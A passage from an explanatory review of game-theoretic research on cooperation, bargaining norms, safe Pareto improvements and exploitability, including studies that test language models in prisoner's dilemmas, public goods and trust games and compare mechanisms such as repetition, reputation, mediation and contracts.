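Neither player can gain by causing a mismatch, so this is not a social dilemma. The difficulty is choosing between the two agreements. A welfare function, which scores an outcome by combining both players' payoffs, offers a principled way to choose, but different welfare functions give different answers:

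- The utilitarian function adds the payoffs. Bach scores 5 and Stravinsky 4, so it recommends Bach.
- The egalitarian function takes the smaller payoff. Bach scores 1 and Stravinsky 2, so it recommends Stravinsky.
- The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over what they get without a deal, which here is 0. Both agreements score 4, but a coin toss that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which scores 4.5. It therefore recommends the coin toss.

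The fair outcome that LAFF enforces is different again: here it means choosing Bach two times in nine.

Impartial welfare functions, which ignore which player gets which payoff, rule out some demands. Suppose the two agreements were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial function must rank (1, 11) and (11, 1) equally, and both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1). So no reasonable impartial function prefers (1, 11). In symmetric games, one solution also satisfies every impartial function. For example, if the agreements were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players could choose between them with a fair coin toss.

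Asymmetric games allow what Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement, in which the players' principals have trained them on incompatible welfare functions. Even two principals who both favor the egalitarian function could disagree, because its recommendation depends on the units used to measure payoffs, and two firms have no obvious common unit for comparing their gains. If the partner counted its payoffs in units half the size, the agreements would be worth (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the egalitarian choice would change from Stravinsky to a coin toss. The Nash recommendation wouldn't change.

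### What happened when separately trained agents met

Stastny and colleagues tested whether two learning methods that produce cooperation in social dilemmas also do so in bargaining problems. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each learner accounts for how its own update will affect its partner's next one. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains one policy to maximize a chosen welfare function and another to punish, and it switches to the punishing policy when the partner seems to defect. The researchers trained versions with a utilitarian welfare function and with one that subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

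Two of the four test games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid, and each earns 1 for any coin it picks up but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its color. The other two games, repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a modified Coin Game, were bargaining problems. In the modified Coin Game, the players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together. This produces the highest total payoff but favors one of them. Each player can also collect a Disagreement coin of its own color alone. Under a norm that penalizes inequality, the disadvantaged player may sometimes take its Disagreement coin.

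The researchers scored each pair by how close it came to the best possible result under each welfare function and kept the highest score, so a pair could get full marks by following either one. In the social dilemmas, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated as well as agents that had trained together. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents came from separate runs with the same welfare function, and sharply when their welfare functions differed.

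LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in Bach or Stravinsky different runs settled on different agreements, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other. The tit-for-tat agents did not treat a mismatch in that game as a defection, so they had no way to respond to it. In the modified Coin Game, they treated some of their partner's moves as defections and punished the partner, even though it was following an impartial norm.

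The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. Stastny and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose training settings by how well agents did in self-play, which may inflate self-play scores relative to cross-play scores. In Bach or Stravinsky, they discarded runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian function learned the egalitarian outcome. In the modified Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian policies, and they labeled the ones slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". Pairs with different labels did only slightly worse in that game than pairs with the same label. The learners were small networks or simple tables of probabilities, and the tit-for-tat agents had access to their partner's exact rewards. Language models have learned much more about human ideas of fairness, but they rarely have access to the other side's payoffs.

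### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. They give the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions rather than one. The agent starts with one of them and draws again from the set if it detects that its partner is following another. If it detects a real defection, it punishes as before. Checking for a difference in norms first prevents the agent from punishing a partner who merely has another idea of fairness.

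This helped in both bargaining games, even when only one agent could switch. In Bach or Stravinsky, pairs came close to the best achievable payoffs and failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. Replacing a single welfare function with a set that contains it leaves neither player worse off if the partner insists on one norm. Stastny and colleagues say this always holds, but it can fail when the partner is flexible too, because the agent may then give up an agreement it could have had by insisting.

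A small calculation, which is only an illustration, shows how much this matters. Take the game above, from the side of the agent that prefers (4, 1). Some of its partners insist on (2, 2), and the others are flexible. Assume that two flexible players end up at each agreement half the time, and ignore the few rounds they need to find one. The agent's average payoffs are:

| | Partner insists on (2, 2) | Partner is flexible |
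|---|---|---|
| **Agent is flexible** | 2 | 3 |
| **Agent insists on (4, 1)** | 0 | 4 |

If a share *s* of partners are stubborn, a flexible agent earns an average of 2*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − *s*, and an insistent agent earns 4 − 4*s*. Insisting is therefore better whenever *s* is below 1/3. With 10% stubborn partners, the insistent agent earns 3.6 and the flexible one 2.9. Likewise, a partner does better by insisting on (2, 2) as long as fewer than a third of the agents it meets insist on (4, 1).

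If everyone starts out flexible, both sides therefore have a reason to start insisting. When a third of each side insists, no one gains by changing, but one pair in nine gets nothing, and average joint welfare falls from 4.5 to 4. That balance is also unstable. If insistence becomes slightly more common on one side, the other side does better by yielding. The population can then drift towards a convention in which every pair reaches a deal, but always the one preferred by the side that became more insistent first.

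Whether a stubborn partner has exploited a flexible agent depends on the benchmark. The agent earns 2, which is more than its security value of 4/3 (the amount it can guarantee by picking Bach a third of the time). Yielding is its best response, and both players earn the same amount. The agent is therefore not exploited as measured by shortfall from the security value, distance from equilibrium or payoff gap. It can count as exploited only by the fair-share measure, and the result then depends on the welfare function. The partner has taken 1 more than its share by the utilitarian standard but exactly its share by the egalitarian one.

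An agent that always insists on (4, 1) gets 0 from the same partner, 4/3 less than it could have guaranteed itself. Guarding against unfair bargains has lowered its worst-case payoff, as it did for LAFF in Chicken.

The agent can also take a middle course, committing to yield to an insistent partner in three matches out of four and hold out in the fourth. If partners know this, insisting earns them 1.5 on average, the same as being flexible, so they gain nothing by it. The agent earns 1.5 a match against insistent partners, compared with 2 if it always yields and 0 if it never does. Removing the incentive to insist means losing a quarter of the deals with partners who sincerely think (2, 2) is fair. The rule resembles the limited forgiveness of generous tit-for-tat, but here the agent has to keep refusing some acceptable deals permanently.

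### How general the trade-off is

Stastny and colleagues claim that there is a fundamental trade-off between exploitability and cooperative robustness, but the main text of their paper supports this only with examples. One is the flexible agent that gives way to a stubborn partner. Another is an agent that tries to guess and accommodate its partner's norm, which lets agents that don't do the same exploit it.

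The appendix covers a case with two welfare functions, each maximized by a pair of policies in equilibrium, where combining one policy from each pair gives a Pareto-dominated result. According to the appendix, neither player can then earn more than the lower of its payoffs under the two norms. The equilibrium conditions alone support only the weaker claim that each player earns no more than it would by adopting its partner's norm. The two bounds coincide when each player follows the norm that favors it, as is usual in bargaining. In the example, the bound is 2 for the agent and 1 for the partner, and both get 0.

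Stastny and colleagues conclude that a policy that does better than this bound against partners with other norms can no longer be in equilibrium, and is exploitable in the sense that someone could gain by deviating. Their result doesn't show how large that gain could be, or whether the agent would fall below its security value.

It has been proved that in repeated games, under some conditions on the payoffs, policies can each maximize their own welfare function in self-play but end up in permanent conflict when they meet. Each policy works like grim trigger, but enforces its own norm instead of cooperation. In Bach or Stravinsky, the action that punishes the partner most is also the action that insists on one's own norm, so two such agents with different norms get 0 in every round.

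The proposition shows that self-play can hide a complete failure to cooperate, but it does not prove that every agent faces the trade-off. It depends on agents that never forgive, which their designers could change. The worked example is more direct evidence of the trade-off, because an agent in it can't both accept every reasonable agreement and give its partner no reason to insist on its preferred terms. But the example assumes that the agents can't commit to side payments or change what happens when they disagree.

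### Making disagreement cheaper

Two parties who can't agree on what is fair may still be able to agree on how to limit their losses when they disagree. A safe Pareto improvement is a commitment that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, develop a version that uses what they call token games.

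In a token game, each player writes a move on paper, and both reveal their moves at the same time. They have already committed to act in the real game, and perhaps to pay each other, according to these moves. They choose the commitments so that each player's payoffs in the token game differ from the original ones only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. This doesn't affect how a player ranks its options, so the two games have the same strategic structure. If players treat games with the same structure the same way, they will play the token game as they would have played the original, and every outcome will be at least as good for both as the one it replaces.

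Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a version of Chicken in which both players get −9 if neither swerves. One player also has a third move, Concede, which it would never choose on its own because swerving is always better for it. Conceding gives the other player 8, and that player can hand some of it back. With suitable commitments, each player gets −2 instead of −9 if neither swerves, and both also get more than before if both swerve.

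The Bach or Stravinsky example has no spare move of this kind, and both agreements are already Pareto-optimal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's first theorem implies that no token game can improve on it without side payments, even if the players can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. Their third theorem implies that side payments make an improvement possible. One such improvement works like this:

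| Outcome of the token game | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the commitment | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick Bach | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Go to Bach |
| Both pick Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | Go to Bach, and the agent pays the partner 1 |
| They disagree | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | Toss a coin between Stravinsky and a mismatch, and the partner pays the agent 1 |

The agent's new payoffs are half its old ones plus 2, so its preferences among gambles are unchanged. Only the agent gains, because the partner's payoff when both pick Bach has to stay at 1, where the total is already the highest possible. Since 1 lies between the partner's other payoffs, rescaling them around that point would lower one of them. The partner therefore has no incentive to sign, and the two players will disagree as often as before.

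Both players can gain by involving an outsider. They commit to going to Bach whichever tokens they pick, and to making payments that leave each of them with its original payoff for the token outcome. This leaves a surplus of 5 if they disagree and 1 if both pick Stravinsky. They sell the outsider the right to this surplus in advance and split the price. If the buyer expects them to disagree a quarter of the time and otherwise to reach each agreement equally often, the right is worth 1.625 to the buyer, so each player can gain about 0.8. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require that the buyer cannot influence play, that the players make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price does not affect what the players expect of each other.

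Another approach relies on agents that can read each other's programs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let programs renegotiate, which means replacing a bad default outcome with one that is better for both. Their programs guarantee each player at least its least-preferred efficient agreement. In the example, that would be 2 for the agent and 1 for the partner, compared with 0 each for disagreement. However, each player must believe that offering to renegotiate won't make its partner bargain harder. This is doubtful, because a partner that knows the agent will make the offer could have a reason to accept fewer outcomes. A natural fix is for the agent to withdraw the offer from partners who respond this way.

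These proposals partly address the trade-off, because they make holding firm less harmful without making an agent more willing to yield. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the proposals neither shift bargaining power nor require agents to agree on what is fair. But it also warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them may lock in commitments that rule such improvements out.

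The players also need binding commitments, known payoffs and often a way to transfer value without loss, and an exchange of messages between two language agents provides none of these. They must agree on which improvement to adopt as well. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and found that side payments made token-game improvements much more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to bargain over which improvement to choose, because players could divide the gains in more ways. The experiments measured which improvements exist, without requiring anyone to adopt them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show that for some kinds of commitment even deciding whether an improvement exists is computationally hard.

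### The stag hunt, where nobody wants to exploit anyone

Caution can also prevent cooperation when both players want the same outcome. In the stag hunt, each of two players chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each player, a hare is worth 3, and hunting a stag alone earns 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both players prefer the first. But hunting hare guarantees 3, so an agent trained to maximize its worst case will always hunt hare. A partner gains nothing by hunting hare when the agent hunts stag, so the agent is protecting itself from an unreliable partner who may not want to exploit it.

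An agent that maximizes its average payoff should hunt stag if its partner does so with a probability *q* for which 4*q* ≥ 3, or at least 75%. Write *r*_c for the payoff from a shared stag, *r*_h for a hare, *r*_s for hunting a stag alone, and Δ for *r*_c − *r*_s. The threshold in general is then

*p*\* = (*r*_h − *r*_s)/Δ.

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, a preprint, examine what happens if designers try to make such an agent more robust by giving it an aversion to variable returns. The agent then values an action at its average return minus β times the standard deviation, where β is the weight it puts on risk. This is the preprint's approximation to a more formal measure of risk. Hare has no variability, but the return from stag has a standard deviation of Δ√(*q*(1 − *q*)). The agent is indifferent between the two when

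*r*_s + *q*Δ − βΔ√(*q*(1 − *q*)) = *r*_h.

Subtracting *r*_s and dividing by Δ gives

*q* − β√(*q*(1 − *q*)) = *p*\*.

The β term is positive whenever the partner is not fully predictable, so the required *q* is higher than *p*\*. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and a risk weight of 0.25, the threshold rises from 75% to about 84%.

| Risk weight β | Confidence in the partner needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|
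| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 96% |

The preprint's formula adds β√(*p*\*(1 − *p*\*))/Δ to the old threshold. The division by Δ does not follow from the earlier steps, because Δ has already canceled. With these payoffs, the formula would put the threshold at about 78%, which understates the effect. It would also make the threshold depend on whether the players count their payoffs in dollars or cents. The direction of the result still holds, even without the approximation. The average return from stag rises with *q*, so an agent that makes any pessimistic adjustment to *q* will need more confidence before it cooperates.

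Suppose two agents each believe there is an 80% chance that the other will hunt stag. Without risk aversion, both hunt stag and get 4. With a risk weight of 0.25, both hunt hare and get 3, although neither had any reason to betray the other. If they learn from what they observe, each will then become less confident that the other will hunt stag. Here, hardening prevents cooperation between well-meaning partners without protecting them from exploitation.

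### Damping the learning instead of the goal

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the agent's goal alone and changing how it learns. Agents that learn together still try out other actions, and an agent can mistake its partner's experiments for a loss of interest in cooperating. It then shifts towards hare, which its partner may mistake in turn. Their method keeps a running estimate *p̂* of how often the partner hunts stag, and it multiplies the learning updates that follow the agent's own stag hunts by a trust factor,

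τ = 1/(1 + β*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)).

With β = 1, updates after hunting stag shrink by 20% if the partner seems to hunt stag half the time, and by about 8% if it seems to do so 90% of the time. Updates after hunting hare stay at full size because that payoff doesn't depend on the partner.

The preprint states a theorem that this lowers the confidence needed for cooperation. Its proof sketch supports the theorem only if the agent's baseline, the average of past rewards against which it judges each new one, is higher than the payoff from hare. With β = 1 and the payoffs above, a baseline of 4 would lower the threshold from 75% to about 70%, while a baseline of 2 would raise it to about 79%. If the baseline always equaled the agent's current average payoff, the threshold wouldn't change. The method therefore helps an agent that remembers a successful partnership to keep cooperating through a run of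 low payoffs, but it would make it harder for an agent with poor past experience to start cooperating.

In the main experiments, the agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with or without the trust factor. The agent with damped updates hunted stag more than 92% of the time, even when the researchers added noise to its opponent's strategy. Ordinary PPO hunted stag about 63% of the time in one setting and 75% in another. An agent with β set to −1, which enlarges the updates, did so about 10% of the time.

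The opponent in these experiments chose its strategy at random at every step, without learning or responding to the other agent. The results therefore can't show whether two learners would keep cooperating, which is the problem the method was designed for. If the random draws favored neither action, the opponent hunted stag about half the time. In the stag hunt that the preprint uses to illustrate its theory, with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 70% of the time. An agent that kept hunting stag with such an opponent in a game like that would lower its own payoff by trusting an unreliable partner.

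Another set of runs varied the agents' attitude to risk and the amount of noise in the partner's behavior. At the highest noise level, risk-averse agents fell to about 50% cooperation, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%. That fits the threshold calculation. But the preprint labels β = 1 risk-averse in these runs and risk-seeking in the main experiments, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. The agents were all small learners in a two-action game, not language models.

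## Tests of existing language models in cooperation games

Unlike the small learners in most of the experiments so far, language models already have habits from general training. Before studying what hardening does to them, it helps to know how much they cooperate without it, and whether the less cooperative ones are harder to exploit. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address the first question. None was designed to answer the second, but two published enough data for a rough answer.

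### Twenty-five models and 38 games

The broadest survey is a single-author preprint, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 textbook games, totalling 826,990 decisions. Each prompt gave the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a request for the next move. Neutral letters stood for the options, so a model couldn't react to words like "cooperate". Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the length in advance.

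The models behaved similarly in games that reward competing or coordinating. Their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, and their scores on an index of competitiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. They differed much more in the ten cooperation games, which included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Cooperation rates in these games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

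| Model | Cooperation rate | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The highest and lowest values in this range come from different experiments. In one, sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies, with five matches per pairing. In the other, nine more expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted strategies, with one match per pairing. Many of the scripts reward cooperation. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 50% for Claude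 Haiku 4.5's partners and 31% for GPT-5 Nano's.

If each model's partners had cooperated half the time, the conditional rates in the table suggest that Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time, Haiku 37% and Nano 2%. This is only a rough correction, because partners also respond to what the model does. The models still differ widely, but the gap between Opus and Haiku shrinks from 32 points to 12. Much of the original gap may therefore come from their partners, though Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative.

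Affonso also calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation, which fits Anthropic's four larger models (all between 69% and 71.5%) better than OpenAI's models (1.5% to 53.7%) or Google's (8.3% to 56.8%). Across successive releases, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5), while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). A rate measured on one release is a poor guide to the next, so these figures may not hold for models released since the tests.

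### Were the less cooperative models harder to exploit?

Affonso doesn't report an exploitability score, but the conditional rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose a model plays ten rounds of one of the study's games, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and follows its conditional rates throughout. The expected totals below are only an illustration, because the rates are averages over all ten cooperation games. They also assume LLaMA cooperates 20% of the time in the first round, its overall rate.

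| Expected total over ten rounds | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.0 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 18.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

GPT-5 Nano scores 1.3 points more than Opus against a constant defector but almost 15 points fewer against a reciprocator. LLaMA scores lower than Opus against both. It cooperates less, and it is easier to exploit because it cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation.

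Among these 25 models, the less cooperative ones were not reliably harder to exploit, at least by a partner who always defects. The four models most likely to cooperate after a defection were Ministral 14B, DeepSeek R1, LLaMA 3.3 70B and GPT-4o Mini, which did so 18% to 24% of the time. All four cooperated less overall than Anthropic's larger models, which cooperated after 4% to 9% of defections.

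A cleverer opponent could exploit the models more. In the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate, Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to 0% in the tenth and last. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Affonso describes cooperation like that of Opus as robust to endgame exploitation, but such cooperation protects only the partner. An opponent that defects in the last round exploits Opus whenever Opus cooperates, although only once per match. No one trained an opponent to find such weaknesses in a particular model, so the estimates of exploitability are lower bounds.

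Affonso labels the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate right after a defection. Tit-for-tat never does either, so telling it apart from grim trigger would require knowing whether the models resume cooperating once the partner does.

All of the reciprocating models also forgave less than a third of defections, the share that an agent can safely forgive in a long match with these payoffs. Opus forgave 4.5%, and at that rate a cycle of retaliation between two copies would last about 22 rounds on average, which is longer than the whole match.

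### One-shot games, and why a model defects

A model may defect to avoid being exploited or to free-ride on others' cooperation. A defensive model should start cooperating once it is protected from exploitation, while a free-rider needs a reason not to take advantage of others. A single move in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't reveal which motive a model has, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

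One test measures how often a model cooperates after its partner has cooperated. GPT-5 Nano did so in 2.1% of these cases, GPT-5 Mini in 10.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 12.5%. Self-protection probably doesn't explain such low rates. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the first round, and they cooperated more than 90% of the time after a partner had, as a guarded but willing partner would.

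Researchers have suspected that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are especially prone to free-riding. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models contributed less than half as much as other models in a public goods game. Affonso's data are mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with its reasoning mode on (39.3%) as with it off (39.8%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated slightly less with it on (26.5% against 28.5%). DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than its standard model V3 (36.6% against 31.0%).

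In one-shot games, models without reasoning defect too. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four social dilemmas:

- Prisoner's dilemma: the payoffs are 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.
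- Traveler's dilemma: two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
- Public goods: each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it in a common pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution.
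- Trust: an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a trustee, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, it gets 0 and the trustee gets 20. If only the trustee cooperates, the investor gets 6 and the trustee 2.

The prompt told each model to maximize its own points. Every model except GPT-4o defected consistently in every game, usually 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

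GPT-4o was also the only model to earn less than its security value in any of the games. It averaged 0.72 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.93 in the public goods game, where defecting guarantees at least 1. In the traveler's dilemma it averaged 1.56, although naming a price of 2 guarantees 2. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models spread according to how much they earned. As the less cooperative models took over, GPT-4o's payoff fell to 0.47 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.52 in the traveler's dilemma.

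This is the clearest case in these studies of lower cooperation coming with lower exploitability. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o work out that an action was best whatever the other player did and then randomize anyway, to "stay unpredictable", so trusting its partners was not its only problem.

The trust game separates the two reasons for defecting, fear of being exploited and free-riding. An investor who expects the trustee to share earns more by investing (10 rather than 6), so its only reason to hold back is the fear of losing its money. The trustee doubles its payoff by keeping the returns, whatever the investor does, so its defection is free-riding. The newer models consistently defected in this game too. As investors they were right to be careful, since the trustees were other models that kept the money.

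Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt for comparison, a game with no temptation to defect against a cooperating partner. The average payoff was 3.67 out of 5. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored lowest, at 3.25 and 3.42, and regularly failed to choose the stag. Some of the lack of cooperation therefore comes from caution, or from failing to see which equilibrium is better.

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. In the one-shot dilemmas, almost no response mentioned trust or the total payoff, apart from a few by Gemini with reasoning. The usual justification was maximizing the model's own payoff. This suggests free-riding, but written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's choice. The models were also instructed to pursue a selfish goal, so the results are better evidence of how they pursue one than of how they would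 behave without it.

### When a partner changes strategy

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, studied how models respond when their partner's behavior changes. They entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The paper reports that the models matched or beat the best classical strategies, rarely defected first, and retaliated but also forgave.

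It measures success partly by wins, which is odd for this game. With these payoffs, two players' totals differ only because of rounds in which one defected while the other cooperated, so the winner of a match is the player that defected on a cooperating partner more often. Tit-for-tat never wins a match. A model that wins many matches is either exploiting its partners or punishing them for longer than they defected.

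In a second experiment, a scripted partner changed strategy partway through a match. When a cooperative partner started defecting, the models' cooperation rate immediately fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues describe the recovery as adaptation, but a model that resumes cooperating would lose points if its partner kept defecting. They do not measure how much an opponent could gain from this, although they note that the models won more slowly against adaptive strategies and suggest that the models' play may have exploitable patterns.

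The study is weak evidence, however. It doesn't name the models, and it compares them with only ten people. According to its introduction, models adapted more slowly than people, but its table shows models recovering in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.25 and a cooperation rate of 81.4% for the models against partners that didn't switch. A player that cooperates this often can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37, so the two figures cannot describe the same rounds.

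### Changing the rules instead of the model

Prompting or training a model to be kinder works only if its developer or user wants that, and may leave it open to exploitation. Tewolde and colleagues instead left the models alone and changed the game. They compared four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and see the moves from the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another.
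- Reputation: the game also continues, but each player meets a randomly chosen partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. In one version, the record also includes what the partner's earlier partners had done before.
- Mediation: players can let a neutral program choose for them. Its plan is public and depends on who else has delegated to it.
- Contract: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

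For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also requires the longer record. Universal defection is an equilibrium under all four too, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

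The table gives the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. It is 0% if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
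| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from the same kind of simulated population as before. Without a mechanism, selection for high earners removes what little cooperation there is. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the high earners are the models that cooperate with each other, so selection makes cooperation nearly universal. But the simulation only changes how common six fixed models are, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model under these rules.

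#### Why changing partners reduced cooperation

Repetition worked well in the two-player games with two actions, and much less well in the other two games. Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round, even though the reputation mechanism let each player see what its new partner had done. Changing partners is the more realistic case for agents that serve different principals and rarely meet the same counterpart twice.

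The models cooperated less with the longer record, although in theory it should help. Suppose that A defects on B because B has exploited others. A short record shows only that A defected, so A's next partner may punish A for enforcing the norm. A longer record also shows that B had exploited others, so the partner can tell that A's defection was justified. The models may have struggled to use so much history, and shortening it seemed to help.

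The models also treated strangers differently from familiar partners. Under the reputation mechanism, they expressed doubts about the partner's intentions in 58% of their written reasoning, far more often than under the other mechanisms, and they never gave reciprocity as a justification. They defected 80% to 100% of the time on partners who had defected in the previous round. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record yet, so a good reputation did little to help a player. Tewolde and colleagues add that free-riding may be easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can spoil cooperation for everyone.

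The models also did not seem to weigh the future as theory predicts. A longer expected game gives a player more reason to protect its reputation, so the average payoff should rise with the chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma with short records, it instead fell from 1.54 at a 70% chance to 1.41 at 80% and 1.32 at 90%.

Changing partners did not lower the models' results in the stag hunt. With changing partners, they averaged 4.96 out of 5 with short records and 4.89 with long ones, compared with 4.79 when they kept the same partner throughout. Cooperation with strangers therefore failed only when a partner could gain by defecting.

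#### How a contract protects a cooperator

Contracts did best on average, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Take the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), and suppose both players have accepted a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that cooperator *x*. The agent's payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | *x* |
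| **Agent defects** | 5 − *x* | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 5 − *x*, or *x* > 2, and against a defector if *x* > 1. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does once *x* exceeds 2. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Tewolde and colleagues used, the threshold is 1.

Suppose that *x* is 2.5. An agent that always cooperates now earns at least 2.5, which is the new security value. If its partner defects, both earn 2.5, which is less than the 3 the partner would earn by cooperating, so neither of two cooperators can gain by switching. "Always cooperate" now has a perfect score on all four measures of exploitability, whereas it had the worst possible score on all four in the original one-shot game. The agent doesn't need to judge how trustworthy its partner is, so this protection doesn't make it less trusting.

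Accepting the contract is also safe. If the partner refuses, the contract has no effect and the agent can defect as before.

Mediation protects an agent in a similar way. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the original payoffs, delegating earns 3 against another delegator, 1 against a defector and 5 against someone who cooperates without delegating. Defecting directly earns 1, 1 and 5 in the same three cases. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting directly, and it is better when the partner also delegates.

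Mediation worked less well than contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even though the winning mediator usually made delegating the sensible choice. After the models that earned more had become more common, the two mechanisms worked equally well.

The contracts the models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, every model except Claude proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time.

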